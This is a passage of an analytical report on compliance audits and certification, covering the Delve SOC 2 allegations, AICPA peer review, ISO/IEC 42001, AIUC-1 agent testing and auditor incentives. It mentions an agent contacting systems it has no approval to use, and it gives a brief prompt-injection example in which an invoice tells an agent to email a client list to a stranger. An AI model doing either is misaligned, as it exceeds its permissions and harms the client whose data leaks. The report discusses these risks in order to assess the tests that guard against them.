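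None of these events is a finding by a court or accounting authority that Delve or its auditors committed fraud. Y Combinator can drop a company for its own reasons, and a complaint contains only one side's allegations. The contractors would probably also have to connect the breach to something Delve did or failed to do. Jeff Brown, an adviser at the security research firm IANS, explains in the firm's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) that a Type II report was never a guarantee of security.

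It is still reasonably clear that the leaked drafts contained repeated text and prepared conclusions, and that Delve has accepted that its auditor network and its communication with clients needed changes. Anyone with the files can check the drafts, and Delve mostly defends the repeated text and prepared conclusions as templates rather than disputing them. The most serious allegation, that auditors signed reports without doing the work, remains unproven.

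### Would anyone have noticed?

Quite a few large customers of DeepDelver's company never looked at its report and simply ticked a box. Other customers asked for the penetration test and the latest risk assessment, and the company lost several deals because it could not pass their reviews. A supplier could still make many sales without meeting a buyer who checked.

A careful reader could have become suspicious without seeing all 494 reports. One control in the Type II drafts was that the company held insurance against cyberattacks. The recorded result was that the auditor could not test this because no attack had occurred, but an auditor can check for insurance by asking to see the policy. If that sentence remained in the signed reports, any buyer who read the page could have noticed the error.

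Even a diligent buyer could not spot other signs from a single report. One company's claim of "no security incidents" is unremarkable, but it is suspicious when 259 companies make it in the same words. SOC 2 reports are kept confidential to prevent misunderstanding, so most buyers never see enough of them to notice the repetition.

The adoption sum from the spread of certificates can be adapted to show when a cheap report makes commercial sense. Let *P* be the supplier's yearly profit from customers who require SOC 2, *r* the share of that profit from customers who read reports and would reject a poor one, and *d* the extra yearly cost of a careful audit. On sales alone, the careful audit is worth buying when

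*r* × *P* > *d*.

Suppose a hypothetical firm makes a profit of $400,000 from these customers, and a careful audit costs an extra $30,000. The firm should pay for the careful audit if customers who read the report account for more than 7.5% of that profit. For a start-up with a profit of $40,000 and the same extra cost, the figure is 75%. A firm whose only such customer is offering a $15,000 trial contract would lose money on the careful audit even if that customer read the whole report.

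A few attentive buyers can therefore keep established suppliers honest but have much less influence on the smallest ones. The calculation also assumes that suppliers can tell a good audit from a bad one, and McKenzie doubts that every founder can. A founder closing a first large sale may see SOC 2 as one more business fee and buy the fastest report in good faith.

Poor audits probably became more likely because buyers didn't read the reports, although that doesn't excuse an auditor who signs without checking. Similarly, suppliers in China put more effort into ISO 9001 when their customers monitored them. Buyers of SOC 2 reports can at least ask questions. Zeltser recommends asking which systems the supplier left out, and IANS suggests asking how many clients the auditor handles in a year and whether it has a business relationship with the software vendor.

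### The AICPA sends reviewers to compare reports

American accounting firms inspect one another's work through a programme called peer review. A reviewer would often read only one SOC 2 file from a firm, and a copied report can look good when there are no others to compare it with. In May 2026 the AICPA alerted reviewers that one file was often not enough, as its technical director for peer review explains in the Journal of Accountancy article *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*.

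Under the new guidance, reviewers should ask how a firm uses outside software, whether it finishes audits unreasonably fast and whether it adapts them to each client. If something looks wrong, the reviewer may pick about five audits led by different partners. The reviewer then checks whether these audits have the same risk assessments, sample sizes and tests, and may compare them with the previous year's reports. An audit counts as "nonconforming" unless it meets professional standards in all material respects. The firm may then have to change its system for managing quality or pay for an outside review of completed audits.

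The AICPA's staff planned, from 1 June 2026, to identify upcoming reviews of firms that do SOC 2 work and to contact the lead reviewers early. For some reviews, a specialist also checks whether the reviewer reached the right conclusion. The AICPA is also considering a SOC Quality Center, which could give participating firms a quality badge. Unless firms could lose the badge, buyers would have another credential to rely on without reading the audit reports.

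Comparing reports is a good test because it can reveal a pattern that a buyer with one report can't see. It should work against firms that copy whole audits, but it will be less effective against a firm that varies the wording and still does little testing, since the reviewer would have to examine the evidence behind each result.

Penalties are the weaker part of the programme. Zeltser, writing about the AICPA's efforts, knew of no firm disciplined for a lax SOC 2 examination. State boards of accountancy can act against accountants, but only after someone reports them, and a client who is happy with an easy report has no reason to. Nobody has a right like Visa's to investigate after a breach and charge for the lapses found, so customers who relied on a SOC 2 report have to seek remedies under their contracts or go to court.

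### What software can check better than people

The scandal has given automated compliance a bad reputation that it only partly deserves. DeepDelver complained largely that Delve automated too little. According to DeepDelver, most of Delve's supposed connections to other software were forms for uploading screenshots, which employees spent hours filling in. Delve disputes this and says it supported more than 120 automated integrations.

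Software that actually connects to a client's systems can produce better evidence than a person with a spreadsheet. In McKenzie's laptop example, an auditor who samples nine of 117 departures will usually overlook two unreturned laptops. A program that compares the personnel records with the list of returned equipment can check all 117 every night. It could also record when a control lapses between audits, as happened at most of the companies in Verizon's payment card data. An employee can edit a screenshot more easily than a record that the software collects directly.

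The program still depends on what the company connects to it, so it will miss a laptop that nobody entered in the equipment list or a database that managers left outside the scope. It can report that two laptops are missing, but an accountant has to decide whether the explanation is good enough. Linton, who criticized the vendors, also told Journal of Accountancy that the tools had shown auditors how to use modern technology with their clients, provided they maintained quality. The trouble begins when the software that gathers the evidence also writes the auditor's conclusions.

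## 2023 to 2026: AI certificates enter purchasing

SOC 2 has no category specifically for how an AI model behaves, and two newer standards address that gap. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages its AI. AIUC-1 covers AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and its testers try to make the agent misbehave. Buyers are asking sellers about AI risk, but most claims that buyers will soon reject sellers without a certificate come from firms that sell audits or have just passed one.

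### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical technology, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. The standard (ISO/IEC, *Information technology*, 2023) is a management system standard like ISO 9001, and any organisation that provides or uses AI can adopt it. It shares its clause numbers, headings and much of its wording with other ISO management standards, so a firm that already holds ISO/IEC 27001, for information security, has less work to do to adopt it.

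The first three clauses cover scope and definitions, and clauses 4 to 10 contain the requirements. Suppose a firm sells software for ranking job applications. Under clause 4, it works out its role, who has a stake in its software (such as employers, applicants and regulators) and which activities its management system will cover. Under clause 5, its top managers must adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. Under clause 6, the firm plans how to assess and treat risks. It must also plan an "AI system impact assessment", a documented study of how the software could affect individuals, groups and society. The study might examine whether the software ranks older applicants lower.

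Clause 7 covers staff, skills and records. Clause 8 requires the firm to carry out the assessments it planned. Clause 9 requires it to monitor the results, audit itself and report to its managers, and clause 10 requires it to correct what went wrong.

The standard does not set a maximum error rate. Clause 6 requires each organisation to set its own criteria for separating acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. Two firms could sell the same ranking software, tolerate different gaps between older and younger applicants, and both pass, provided that each had reasons for its limit and kept to it. The standard's definition of a control includes a note that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect".

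Annex A of the standard lists 38 controls under nine objectives. The table gives examples of questions an auditor might ask the recruitment firm, but the controls themselves are worded more generally.

| Part of Annex A | Subject | Possible question |
|---|---|---|
| A.2 | AI policy | Which uses of the software has the firm ruled out? |
| A.3 | Internal organisation | Whom can an employee tell about a problem? |
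| A.4 | Resources | What data, tools and skills does the software depend on? |
| A.5 | Impact assessment | Whom could a bad ranking harm? |
| A.6 | Development and life cycle | How does the firm test a new version before release? |
| A.7 | Data | Where did the old applications used for training come from? |
| A.8 | Information for others | What do employers learn about the software's limits? |
| A.9 | Use of AI | Do people use the software only for its intended purpose? |
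| A.10 | Suppliers, partners and customers | Who is responsible for a fault in a model that the firm rents? |

A company does not have to apply all 38 controls. It writes a "statement of applicability", which lists the controls it considers necessary and explains why it included or left out each one. It can also add controls of its own. Tesseract Academy's *The Only Public Crosswalk to ISO 42001 Names Zero of Its Controls* (2026), a consultancy's study of what buyers can check, warns that the certificate alone does not show which controls the holder left out. A buyer who wants to know has to ask for the statement.

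ISO/IEC 42001's provisions on suppliers could help the standard spread. It lists managing the firms that provide or develop AI for the organisation as a crucial process. The recruitment firm probably rents its language model from a larger developer, and it has to show the auditor how it manages that dependence. The developer's own certificate is convenient proof, as a supplier's ISO 9001 certificate is for a manufacturer. But the standard does not require suppliers to be certified, so the firm could instead send the developer a questionnaire or test the model itself.

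### The same certificate for different things

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in November 2024. The certificate covers four named services: Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. Customers can therefore check whether the service they want to buy is covered.

The certificate that the Danish software company Auditdata (2026) received in April 2026 differs in scope, mostly covering AI as a tool for the company's own staff. It includes the use of AI to support software development and the operation and improvement of products, as well as the use of AI in consulting and internal work. It does not authorise the labelling of products.

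A hospital that wanted to know whether an AI feature was reliable would learn little from either certificate, but with AWS's it could at least confirm that the auditor had looked at how the company manages that service. AWS's certificate does not cover its customers. A start-up that builds a medical chatbot on Bedrock can show that its supplier passed an audit, but the audit did not include the chatbot.

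### AIUC-1 puts the agent itself to the test

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up whose founders came from Anthropic, introduced the AIUC-1 standard in July 2025 and revises it every quarter. The July 2026 revision made changes for coding agents, which write and run software. ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, is still in its first edition.

AIUC-1 groups its requirements under six principles: security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and societal impact. KPMG (2026) announced that its American firm had earned an AIUC-1 certificate for aIQ Capture, an agent KPMG developed. The agent went through more than 900 technical tests. Some checked for invented answers or unsafe content, and others used prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. For example, an invoice might contain a line telling the agent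 to email its client list to a stranger.

An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would check whether KPMG had planned such tests, assigned someone to run them and acted on the results. AIUC-1 requires someone to run the tests and see what the agent does, which is far more informative about a product. KPMG's announcement gives no pass rate. Even if an agent passed all 900 tests, and they were a random sample of the situations it would meet, its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 3 ÷ 900, or one in 300. At that rate, an agent that handled 10,000 tasks a day would fail on about 33 of them. The everyday rate is probably lower, because adversarial tests are harder than ordinary work, but a determined attacker will look for the weakness that the tests missed.

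AIUC also sells insurance for AI agents, which could give it a reason to test carefully that an ordinary certification body lacks. Let *L* be the amount of cover, *q* the extra yearly chance of a claim that a careless audit lets through, and *k* the share of each claim that falls on the company doing the certifying. If every claim uses the full cover, a careless audit costs that company

*k* × *q* × *L*

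a year. With cover of $1 million and an extra 2% chance of a claim, this is $20,000 if the certifier bears the whole loss. It would then be worth spending another $10,000 on a careful audit. If other insurers bear 90% of the loss, a careless audit costs the certifier only $2,000, and the financial reason for the careful one disappears unless those insurers insist on it. A buyer who takes comfort from the insurance should therefore ask who pays the claims. The incentive is also absent when a certified company buys no policy, and KPMG's announcement mentions insurance only as one of AIUC's services.

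More than 250 security leaders from large American companies belong to the consortium that helps shape AIUC-1. Many of them presumably influence what their employers buy, so the standard may reflect buyers' concerns better than one written by sellers. These leaders could also become its first significant source of demand. But KPMG joined the consortium when it received its AIUC-1 certificate, and AIUC's co-founder described the deal as "opening the door to a broader assurance relationship". KPMG may end up holding the certificate, helping to write the rules and earning money from related audits.

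### Who has obtained them

Many holders of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates claim to have been first at something, and the claims are hard to reconcile. AWS calls itself the first major cloud provider to announce an accredited certificate, in November 2024. *Cyber security e AI* (Savini, 2026), a talk by a manager at the certification company DNV, dates the world's first certificate to 16 December 2024 and names the IT company Cognizant as its holder. AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)* (2026) names Anthropic as the first holder, in January 2025. Anthropic did get a certificate that month, but the handbook is wrong that it was first, because AWS had announced its own two months earlier.

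By August 2026 the certificate holders included AWS, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Cloud, Microsoft and IBM, according to CEPA, a research centre on European and American policy. The handbook also lists the software company UiPath and Changi Airport in Singapore. KPMG (2025) announced a certificate for its international entity on 31 December 2025, after its member firms in Australia, Spain, India and the United States had obtained their own. In March 2026 Saudi Arabia's national standards body became the first organisation in the country to earn a certificate from the British Standards Institution (BSI, *SASO is first organization in Saudi Arabia to achieve AIMS certification*, 2026).

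These announcements suggest that the certificate is still uncommon. Companies advertise being first because their rivals don't have it yet, while few software firms would issue a press release about a SOC 2 report today. The order of adoption also differs from the usual account of ISO 9001, in which large buyers pressed their suppliers. Many early holders of ISO/IEC 42001 are among the industry's largest suppliers and have compliance departments that can handle another audit, so their certificates are not evidence that customers forced them to get certified.

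The airport and the Saudi standards body may affect the supply chain more, because they probably buy more AI than they sell. Certified users of AI might start to assess their suppliers, as Japanese factories certified to ISO 14001 did.

#### How many certificates exist

ISO's yearly survey, the usual source for certificate counts, first included ISO/IEC 42001 in its 2025 edition. Global ACI, the organisation that now coordinates accreditation bodies, highlighted the totals for the largest standards in its announcement, *ISO Survey 2025* (2026). ISO 9001 had the most, with 1,611,729 valid certificates at the end of 2025. The survey counts only certificates from accredited certification bodies, so it omits any sold by unaccredited companies.

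The figures that holders and certifiers give for ISO/IEC 42001 are much smaller. *Among the Giants* (2026), an October press release from the Malaysian technology company Aventra Group, puts the number of certified organisations at fewer than 400 worldwide and fewer than ten in Malaysia. Aventra gives no source, and it benefits from a low number because it had just been certified itself. Savini's count is firmer but covers only one certifier, DNV, which had issued 46 certificates worldwide by 23 June 2026, six of them in Italy. Since there are several certifiers, that figure is consistent with a total in the hundreds but doesn't rule out a thousand or more.

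For comparison, Global STD (2025) cites the 2024 survey's total of 96,709 ISO/IEC 27001 certificates. If Aventra Group's figure is roughly right, there is about one AI certificate for every 240 information security certificates. Even if the true number of AI certificates is five times higher, ISO/IEC 42001 remains rare among companies that already pay for a closely related audit.

Nearly all sellers of AI products still do business without ISO/IEC 42001 certification. The low number of certificates after only three years does not mean that the standard has failed, since even ISO 9001 had a head start from its British predecessor.

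AIUC-1 is even newer. KPMG names Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable as other companies with certified AI operations, which suggests that the standard's early users are firms that sell AI products to businesses.

#### The accountants join in

In October 2026 the AICPA, which created SOC 2, announced an AI programme with AIUC. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The word "certification" is a change for the AICPA, which does not use it for SOC 2.

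The partnership could give AIUC access to accounting firms' SOC 2 clients, which a better test or more venture capital would not easily provide. These firms examine many software companies every year, and a client preparing for one examination is a natural customer for another. If the programme spreads this way, it may also inherit SOC 2's troubles, including auditors getting most of their clients from software vendors. Even with a reputable partner, AIUC would still need buyers to ask for the new certificate.

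### What the evidence of demand amounts to

In *Why ISO 42001 Is About to Become Table Stakes*, Rick Orloff gives the most confident forecast: he expects the certificate to become a minimum condition for competing within two years. Orloff is a security executive who advises A-LIGN, which sells ISO/IEC 42001 audits. He cites a 2026 survey in which four out of five organisations said customers ask them directly how they manage AI risk.

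That figure is good evidence that buyers are asking questions, the mildest of the four degrees of requirement. It does not show that customers asked for ISO/IEC 42001, or that any supplier lost a sale over a poor answer. Orloff adds that legal departments are rewriting their contract terms and that purchasing departments have started to filter suppliers, but names no contract, tender or lost customer.

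His most useful observation, which runs against A-LIGN's commercial interest, is that prospects accept a seller's assurance that ISO/IEC 42001 is "on our roadmap". A requirement that a supplier can meet with a plan is weak. For example, a firm's adoption threshold of 15% assumes that every buyer who insists on certification would otherwise leave. If nine out of ten of them would accept a promise instead, the threshold rises to 150%, and the firm would not certify for the sake of sales even if every customer asked.

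Orloff also writes that he would not accept the same promise two years in a row without progress. If half of the customers took that view, the threshold would fall to 30%. The number of certified firms could then rise quickly without more buyers asking, because buyers would change how they treat suppliers who say no.

Aventra Group makes a bolder claim, that its certificate lets clients skip supplier reviews that usually take months. A buyer who did this would treat certification as a reason to prefer a supplier, which is the second degree. But the claim comes from Aventra's own advertisement, and it seems inconsistent with what the certificate covers, because a client would still need to know which product the auditor looked at and where its data goes.

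CEN-CENELEC's *IFAN publishes full report of International Standards Users Survey 2025* summarises 861 responses. Quality and safety were the main reasons for using standards day to day, though supplier requirements and regulatory compliance were also among them. The survey covered all kinds of standards, and small and medium-sized firms and European organisations dominated the sample, so it shows only that purchasing can create demand for a standard, not whether it has done so for AI certificates.

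ISO/IEC 42001 has therefore probably reached the first degree and, with some buyers, the second. Some contracts may well require it already, since large customers can set their own terms and seldom publish them. It has not reached the fourth degree, in which hardly any uncertified firms remain in the market, because too few firms hold the certificate. AIUC-1 is at an earlier stage, although members of its consortium could advance it quickly by requiring it in their own companies' contracts.

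#### Governments and insurers

Public purchasing gave ISO 9001 much of its early value, and it could do the same for AI certificates. Faveri and colleagues describe procurement as part of a government's "power of the purse", which changes companies' behaviour without a general law. American states have begun to use this power. Most of their early AI laws dealt with the government's own use of AI, and several added requirements for public purchasing. By January 2025 about 13 states also had executive orders on AI, mostly about whether and how state agencies should use it.

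These rules do not necessarily favour a general certificate. A New York City law of 2021 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless it has had an independent bias audit within the past year. The recruitment firm's customers in New York therefore need an audit of the tool itself, and a certificate for the firm's management does not replace it. Federal policy has also been unsteady. The Biden administration's executive order on AI directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write guidelines, and the Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025. Defence suppliers in the last century had much longer to adapt to one set of rules.

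Insurers could make certification a de facto requirement if they refused to cover AI losses at uncertified companies, or charged those companies much more. Policy wording or premiums would show whether this was happening. An insurer that offers cover to certified companies does not, by doing so, prevent others from buying it elsewhere. AIUC's combination of certificate and insurance would put real pressure on sellers only if their customers demanded the insurance, or if other insurers stopped covering agents that had not passed.

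### European law favours a different standard

European law helped make ISO 9000 valuable. On 13 March 2026, the European standards organisation CEN approved ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard without changing the text, which might appear to give it the same advantage. The standards bodies of 34 countries, including the United Kingdom, had to adopt it by September and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

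This duty applies to the standards bodies, so the European version of ISO/IEC 42001 is as voluntary for a German software company as the original was.

CEN's approval also does not by itself help a company prove that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Some standards give a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities assume a company meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence to the contrary. A standard has this effect only once the European Commission formally recognises it. CEN and its electrical counterpart CENELEC published a separate standard for this purpose in July 2026. As CEPA explains, it covers how providers of high-risk AI systems organise and document their quality controls, and it will give the presumption once the Commission recognises it.

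ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act overlap, but they serve different interests. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the recruitment firm manages AI to meet its own objectives and sets its own limits on risk. The AI Act treats software that ranks job applicants as high-risk and imposes duties on its provider to protect others, whatever the firm's objectives are. A well-run management system may help the firm carry out those duties, but an auditor could still find that the firm followed its own policy even though the policy fell short of the law.

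The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Orloff had listed the start of these duties in 2026 as one of two legal changes behind the demand for ISO/IEC 42001. The other, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, had its first deadline in September 2026 and applies in full in 2027, but it covers the security of digital products in general.

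The delay could lead some buyers to lose interest in AI paperwork until the law applies. Others may want a certificate because the law gives them nothing to rely on yet. The AI video company Synthesia told CEPA that standards had given it structure while regulation lagged behind. For sellers of high-risk systems, the loss of interest seems likely to be the larger effect. The European standard is now more likely to be ready when they need it, and a firm with a limited budget has good reason to wait for the standard that carries legal weight. CEPA expects companies to adopt both the existing standards and the European one, and warns that small vendors may struggle with the cost.

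### Should buyers require a certificate?

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) makes a case for certification that does not depend on the law. It argues that companies which invest in safety and oversight cannot prove it to outsiders, so the market does not reward them. It compares this to the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers who cannot tell good products from bad ones will not pay extra for either.

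Suppose that careful and careless vendors are equally common and buyers can't tell their products apart. The careful product is worth $100,000 to a buyer and the careless one $40,000, so the buyer will pay at most the average, $70,000. If the careful product costs $80,000 to make, nobody can sell it at a profit, and only careless vendors stay in the market. A certificate that only careful vendors could get would let them charge up to $100,000. They could then make a profit as long as the certificate cost less than $20,000 per sale.

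Investors appear to have a similar problem. In a survey of 56 venture capital practitioners that Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible AI practices were likely to do better financially. Only 27% felt their firm had expertise in the subject, and 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The sample is small, but many purchasing managers are plausibly in the same position.

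Publishing more information may not solve the problem. A company that publicly documents its system's weaknesses gives material to competitors and to anyone who wants to sue, while a rival that stays silent avoids both risks. With a certificate, the company can show the weaknesses to an auditor and publish only the result, but this also makes it harder for outsiders to find out when the auditor was wrong.

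The argument supports some certificates better than others. Papakonstantinou and colleagues distinguish responsible AI, which concerns a company's internal processes, from trustworthy AI, which concerns results that outsiders can verify. They want certificates for trustworthy AI, including evidence that a system does some good in use. ISO/IEC 42001 certifies a process. It will separate careful vendors from careless ones only to the extent that careless ones find it hard to write the documents and follow them during the audit, and the history of ISO 9001 gives little reason to expect that they will. AIUC-1 comes closer because it tests whether an agent resists attacks, which paperwork cannot make it do. But the test takes place before most of the real use and does not measure whether customers are better off.

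A buyer who wants to require one of these certificates today would therefore do best to ask for AIUC-1 or a similar test for an important agent, and to treat ISO/IEC 42001 as a sign that someone at the supplier is responsible for its AI systems. That sign is of some use, because a supplier with no inventory of its AI systems and nobody responsible for them is unlikely to notice when one fails.

### Why the demand could stall

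Competition between standards may limit the adoption of all of them. In the earlier example of five firms that buy from one another, outside buyers who accounted for 12% of each firm's profit were enough to start a chain of certification. Suppose that buyers accounting for 7% now insist on ISO/IEC 42001, buyers accounting for 5% insist on AIUC-1, and each certificate costs as much as the original one. The most willing firm will pay for a certificate only if it protects at least 10% of its profit, so it gets neither. Getting both would protect the full 12% but double the cost, which raises the threshold to 20%. No firm certifies, although as many buyers want proof as before. If all the buyers accepted either certificate, the chain would start again.

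AIUC presents its standard as a way to put ISO/IEC 42001 and other frameworks into practice, which may persuade some buyers to see the two as complements. Some other frameworks are only weakly linked. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which many American companies follow, has no official certificate. NIST publishes a table that connects the framework to ISO/IEC 42001, using the standard's final draft rather than the published version. Tesseract Academy found 281 references in the table, 202 to guidance and 79 to the main clauses, but none directly to the 38 controls in Annex A. A company that has done the work for NIST must still match it to those controls itself before it can write its statement of applicability.

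Certificates can also be difficult to check. Nine months after BSI announced that the British accreditation body UKAS had accredited it for ISO/IEC 42001, Tesseract Academy searched more than 9,000 records in the UKAS register and found no mention of the standard. The main international database does not let users list the certificates issued by a given certification body. Tesseract Academy sells audits of suppliers' claims, so it profits when buyers distrust those claims, but anyone can repeat its search. It advises buyers to ask for the certificate number, the statement of applicability, and the date on which the certification body was accredited for this standard. The date matters because ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems, was published only in July 2025, after AWS and Anthropic had received their certificates.

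The certificate saves buyers less work than expected if they still have to ask these questions. Orloff gives two further examples of what ISO/IEC 42001 will not detect: an agent that starts communicating with systems it has no approval to use, and a software supplier that quietly replaces its language model with a cheaper one that the customer has banned. A bank worried about the second problem will write its own question about it, and then probably a clause requiring the supplier to announce any change of model. Once its questionnaire covers its real concerns, the bank can easily add a line about ISO/IEC 42001 and ignore the answer.

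A shared audit saves the most work when buyers have similar questions, and buyers of AI do not yet agree on what to ask. The recruitment firm's customers care about bias, a law firm cares about invented citations, and a software company wants to know whether a coding agent can delete its database. A general certificate would help most with the questions they share, such as who is responsible and how the supplier records incidents. For the rest, they may write stricter versions for their own industries, as large buyers did with ISO 9000.

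## 2024 to 2026: who audits AI systems and how closely

If buyers begin to require AI certificates, symbolic adoption is likely to grow, and auditors will face four pressures that also affected earlier standards. The audited company pays the auditor and can choose a different one next time. Buyers often check only that a certificate exists. The owner of the standard may also earn more when more companies pass.

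AI certification is too new for anyone to know whether audits are becoming easier to pass. But the rules for auditors already exist, and a field experiment on pollution audits gives some idea of how well such rules work.

### How the four pressures apply to AI

The fee for a single AI audit is probably too small to tempt a large audit firm into leniency, but the client may buy much more from the firm. Schellman (2026) lists SOC reports, payment card assessments, ISO/IEC 42001 certification and AI red teaming (attempts to make a system misbehave) among its services. A cloud company that buys all four could take them all elsewhere after one bad result. Research on credit ratings suggests that the risk of losing business can affect ratings. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two rating agencies,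 one paid by the companies it rates and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

A company that wants ISO/IEC 42001 certification can get quotes from several certification bodies and choose the cheapest or least demanding. AIUC-1 gives vendors less choice. They pick the audit firm that gathers evidence and decide which agent to submit, but AIUC runs the technical tests itself, so they cannot choose an easier tester.

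Buyers who don't read audit reports are especially likely to be misled when a supplier offers SOC 2 as proof that its AI is sound. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, pointed out in August 2026 that SOC 2 has no AI-specific criteria, so two clean reports may rest on different tests. For example, if two firms sell software for ranking job applications, one firm's auditor might check who can change the language model and whether anyone reviews the change, while the other's might check only passwords and backups. Both firms could truthfully say they passed. The Cloud Security Alliance helped develop AIUC-1, so it has some interest in SOC 2's shortcomings, but anyone can confirm this one by reading the criteria.

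KPMG's *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) advises buyers reading an audit report to be wary if the auditor mostly asked staff questions, or examined only one example of a control that was supposed to work all year. For example, one security alert shows that the alarm works, but not that anyone responds to it. KPMG sells audits and benefits when buyers distrust cheap ones, but the advice is sound.

Owners of standards vary widely in how much they gain from more certificates. ISO sells copies of its standards and issues no certificates, so it gains little from a lax audit. BSI publishes the British edition of ISO/IEC 42001 and also certifies companies against it. AIUC issues every AIUC-1 certificate, so it has the most direct interest of the three in how many companies pass.

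### ISO/IEC 42006 sets rules for certification bodies

ISO/IEC 42006 is the 2025 standard for bodies that certify AI management systems. The *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* reproduces its clauses in a checklist for certification bodies that apply for accreditation from NABCB, India's accreditation board.

An auditor needs a university-level education, four years of work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI systems, as well as 24 hours of training and recent audit experience. To lead a team, an auditor also needs experience under someone who has conducted at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Until the end of 2027, ISO/IEC 27001 audits can count instead, because few people have done enough AI audits to train the rest.

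One year of AI work is a low requirement for auditors, since someone who spent that year on chatbots may know little about software that reads X-rays. The rules partly address this by requiring the audit team as a whole to understand the kind of AI it is auditing.

ISO/IEC 42006 also limits how far certification bodies can compete by doing less work. They must calculate audit time using an annex to the standard, and can divide that time among the audit team but not reduce the total. According to Sensiba, an American audit firm, the calculation starts from the number of people involved in the audited company's AI work. Sensiba estimates five auditor days for a company that develops AI products and has one to ten such people.

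Headcount predicts the amount of paperwork better than it predicts the possible harm. Eight people could run an app that gives medical advice to two million users, and another eight could sell a tool that sorts invoices, yet both companies' audits would start from five days. The certification body also has to consider risk and complexity, which should lengthen the medical app's audit, but it then has to justify the higher price to a client who can ask another certification body.

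Other rules address conflicts of interest. A certification body can't advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on AI, information security, data protection or risk management, or carry out their internal audits. The person who grants the certificate must not have taken part in the audit. The general rules for certification bodies also list commissions for referring clients as a threat to impartiality, and forbid any suggestion that certification will be easier with a particular consultant. These general rules would have applied to a sales network like the one in the Delve case if its auditors had issued ISO certificates.

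Before the audit, the client must say whether it will withhold confidential material, such as source code or raw data. If the certification body cannot do a proper audit without that material, the audit cannot go ahead. This rule is useful for AI, where developers have good reasons for secrecy, but it relies on the certification body to refuse work it would be paid for.

### Who checks the auditors

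National accreditation bodies apply these rules. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, a representative of the accreditation body spends about a week each year at an ISO/IEC 27001 audit firm, reviewing the firm's quality system and a sample of the previous year's audits. The accreditation body can withdraw its approval of the firm. BSI has British and Dutch accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001, and Schellman was the first firm to obtain accreditation for that standard from ANAB, an American accreditation body.

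Reading an old audit file is a good way to find missing steps or an unqualified auditor. It is less likely to reveal a problem that the auditor saw and left out, because the reviewer usually has no other results to compare with the auditor's.

AIUC approves the auditors for its own standard, and no accreditation body supervises AIUC. Schellman became the first approved auditor in February 2026 and called itself "accredited", but the approval came from AIUC, unlike Schellman's accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001, which had come from a national body. Sensiba has since received provisional approval. AIUC can drop an auditor who does poor work, which gives auditors a reason to satisfy AIUC as well as their clients.

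### AIUC runs the tests and others carry the risk

AIUC writes the standard, approves the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and arranges insurance. When AIUC launched, Fortune (2025) reported that the company planned to build insurance, auditing and certification together, and that its investors included Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. Combining these roles creates a possible conflict of interest, and Mann's investment creates another when AIUC tests an agent built on Anthropic's models, although how much that matters depends on the size of his stake.

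Combining the roles gives AIUC useful information that an ISO committee lacks. AIUC sees how every certified agent fails, so it can add new attacks to the tests quickly. If it also receives customers' claims through the insurance business, it can learn which tests predict real losses.

The arrangement is weakest when an agent does badly in the tests. AIUC then has to choose between losing a customer by refusing a certificate and helping the vendor to pass. According to Sensiba, vendors receive the certificate only after fixing the vulnerabilities that the tests uncover. This improves the agent if the fixes are general and AIUC retests it with new attacks. But if the vendor only blocks the prompts that succeeded, and AIUC reruns the same prompts, the agent will pass without being much safer.

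AIUC's insurance might discourage lax testing, but AIUC does not appear to carry most of the risk. The Star's *What if AI goes rogue?* (2025) reports that AIUC works with large insurance companies to provide the policies. The policies cover losses of up to $50 million, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*, which quotes AIUC's claim that "the world's most trusted insurers" back them. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* lists AIUC as one of three coverholders at the Lloyd's of London insurance market that sell AI liability cover. Coverholders sell policies on behalf of insurers, who normally pay the claims.

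AIUC therefore probably bears only a small share of each claim (*k* in the earlier calculation of the cost of a careless audit), unless its commission depends heavily on claims. Most of the pressure to audit carefully has to come from the insurers, who can raise prices or stop letting AIUC sell their policies.

Insurers may need years to notice lax testing. If they insure 100 certified agents, and a carefully tested agent has a 1% chance of causing a claim each year, they should expect about one claim a year. If lax testing doubles that chance to 2%, they should expect two, but they still have a 40% chance of seeing no more than one in a given year. AIUC would receive its certification fees in the meantime. Insurers that examine the test results before offering cover don't have to wait for the claims.

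Insurance may nevertheless become more important. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026), by a researcher who has since joined AIUC, reports that some insurers are starting to exclude AI risks from their policies. Companies that lose that cover will have more reason to buy a separate AI policy, and perhaps the certificate that goes with it. Buyers who rely on AIUC's insurance as a sign of careful testing have reason to ask whether the insurer that pays the claims has reviewed the tests.

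### An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

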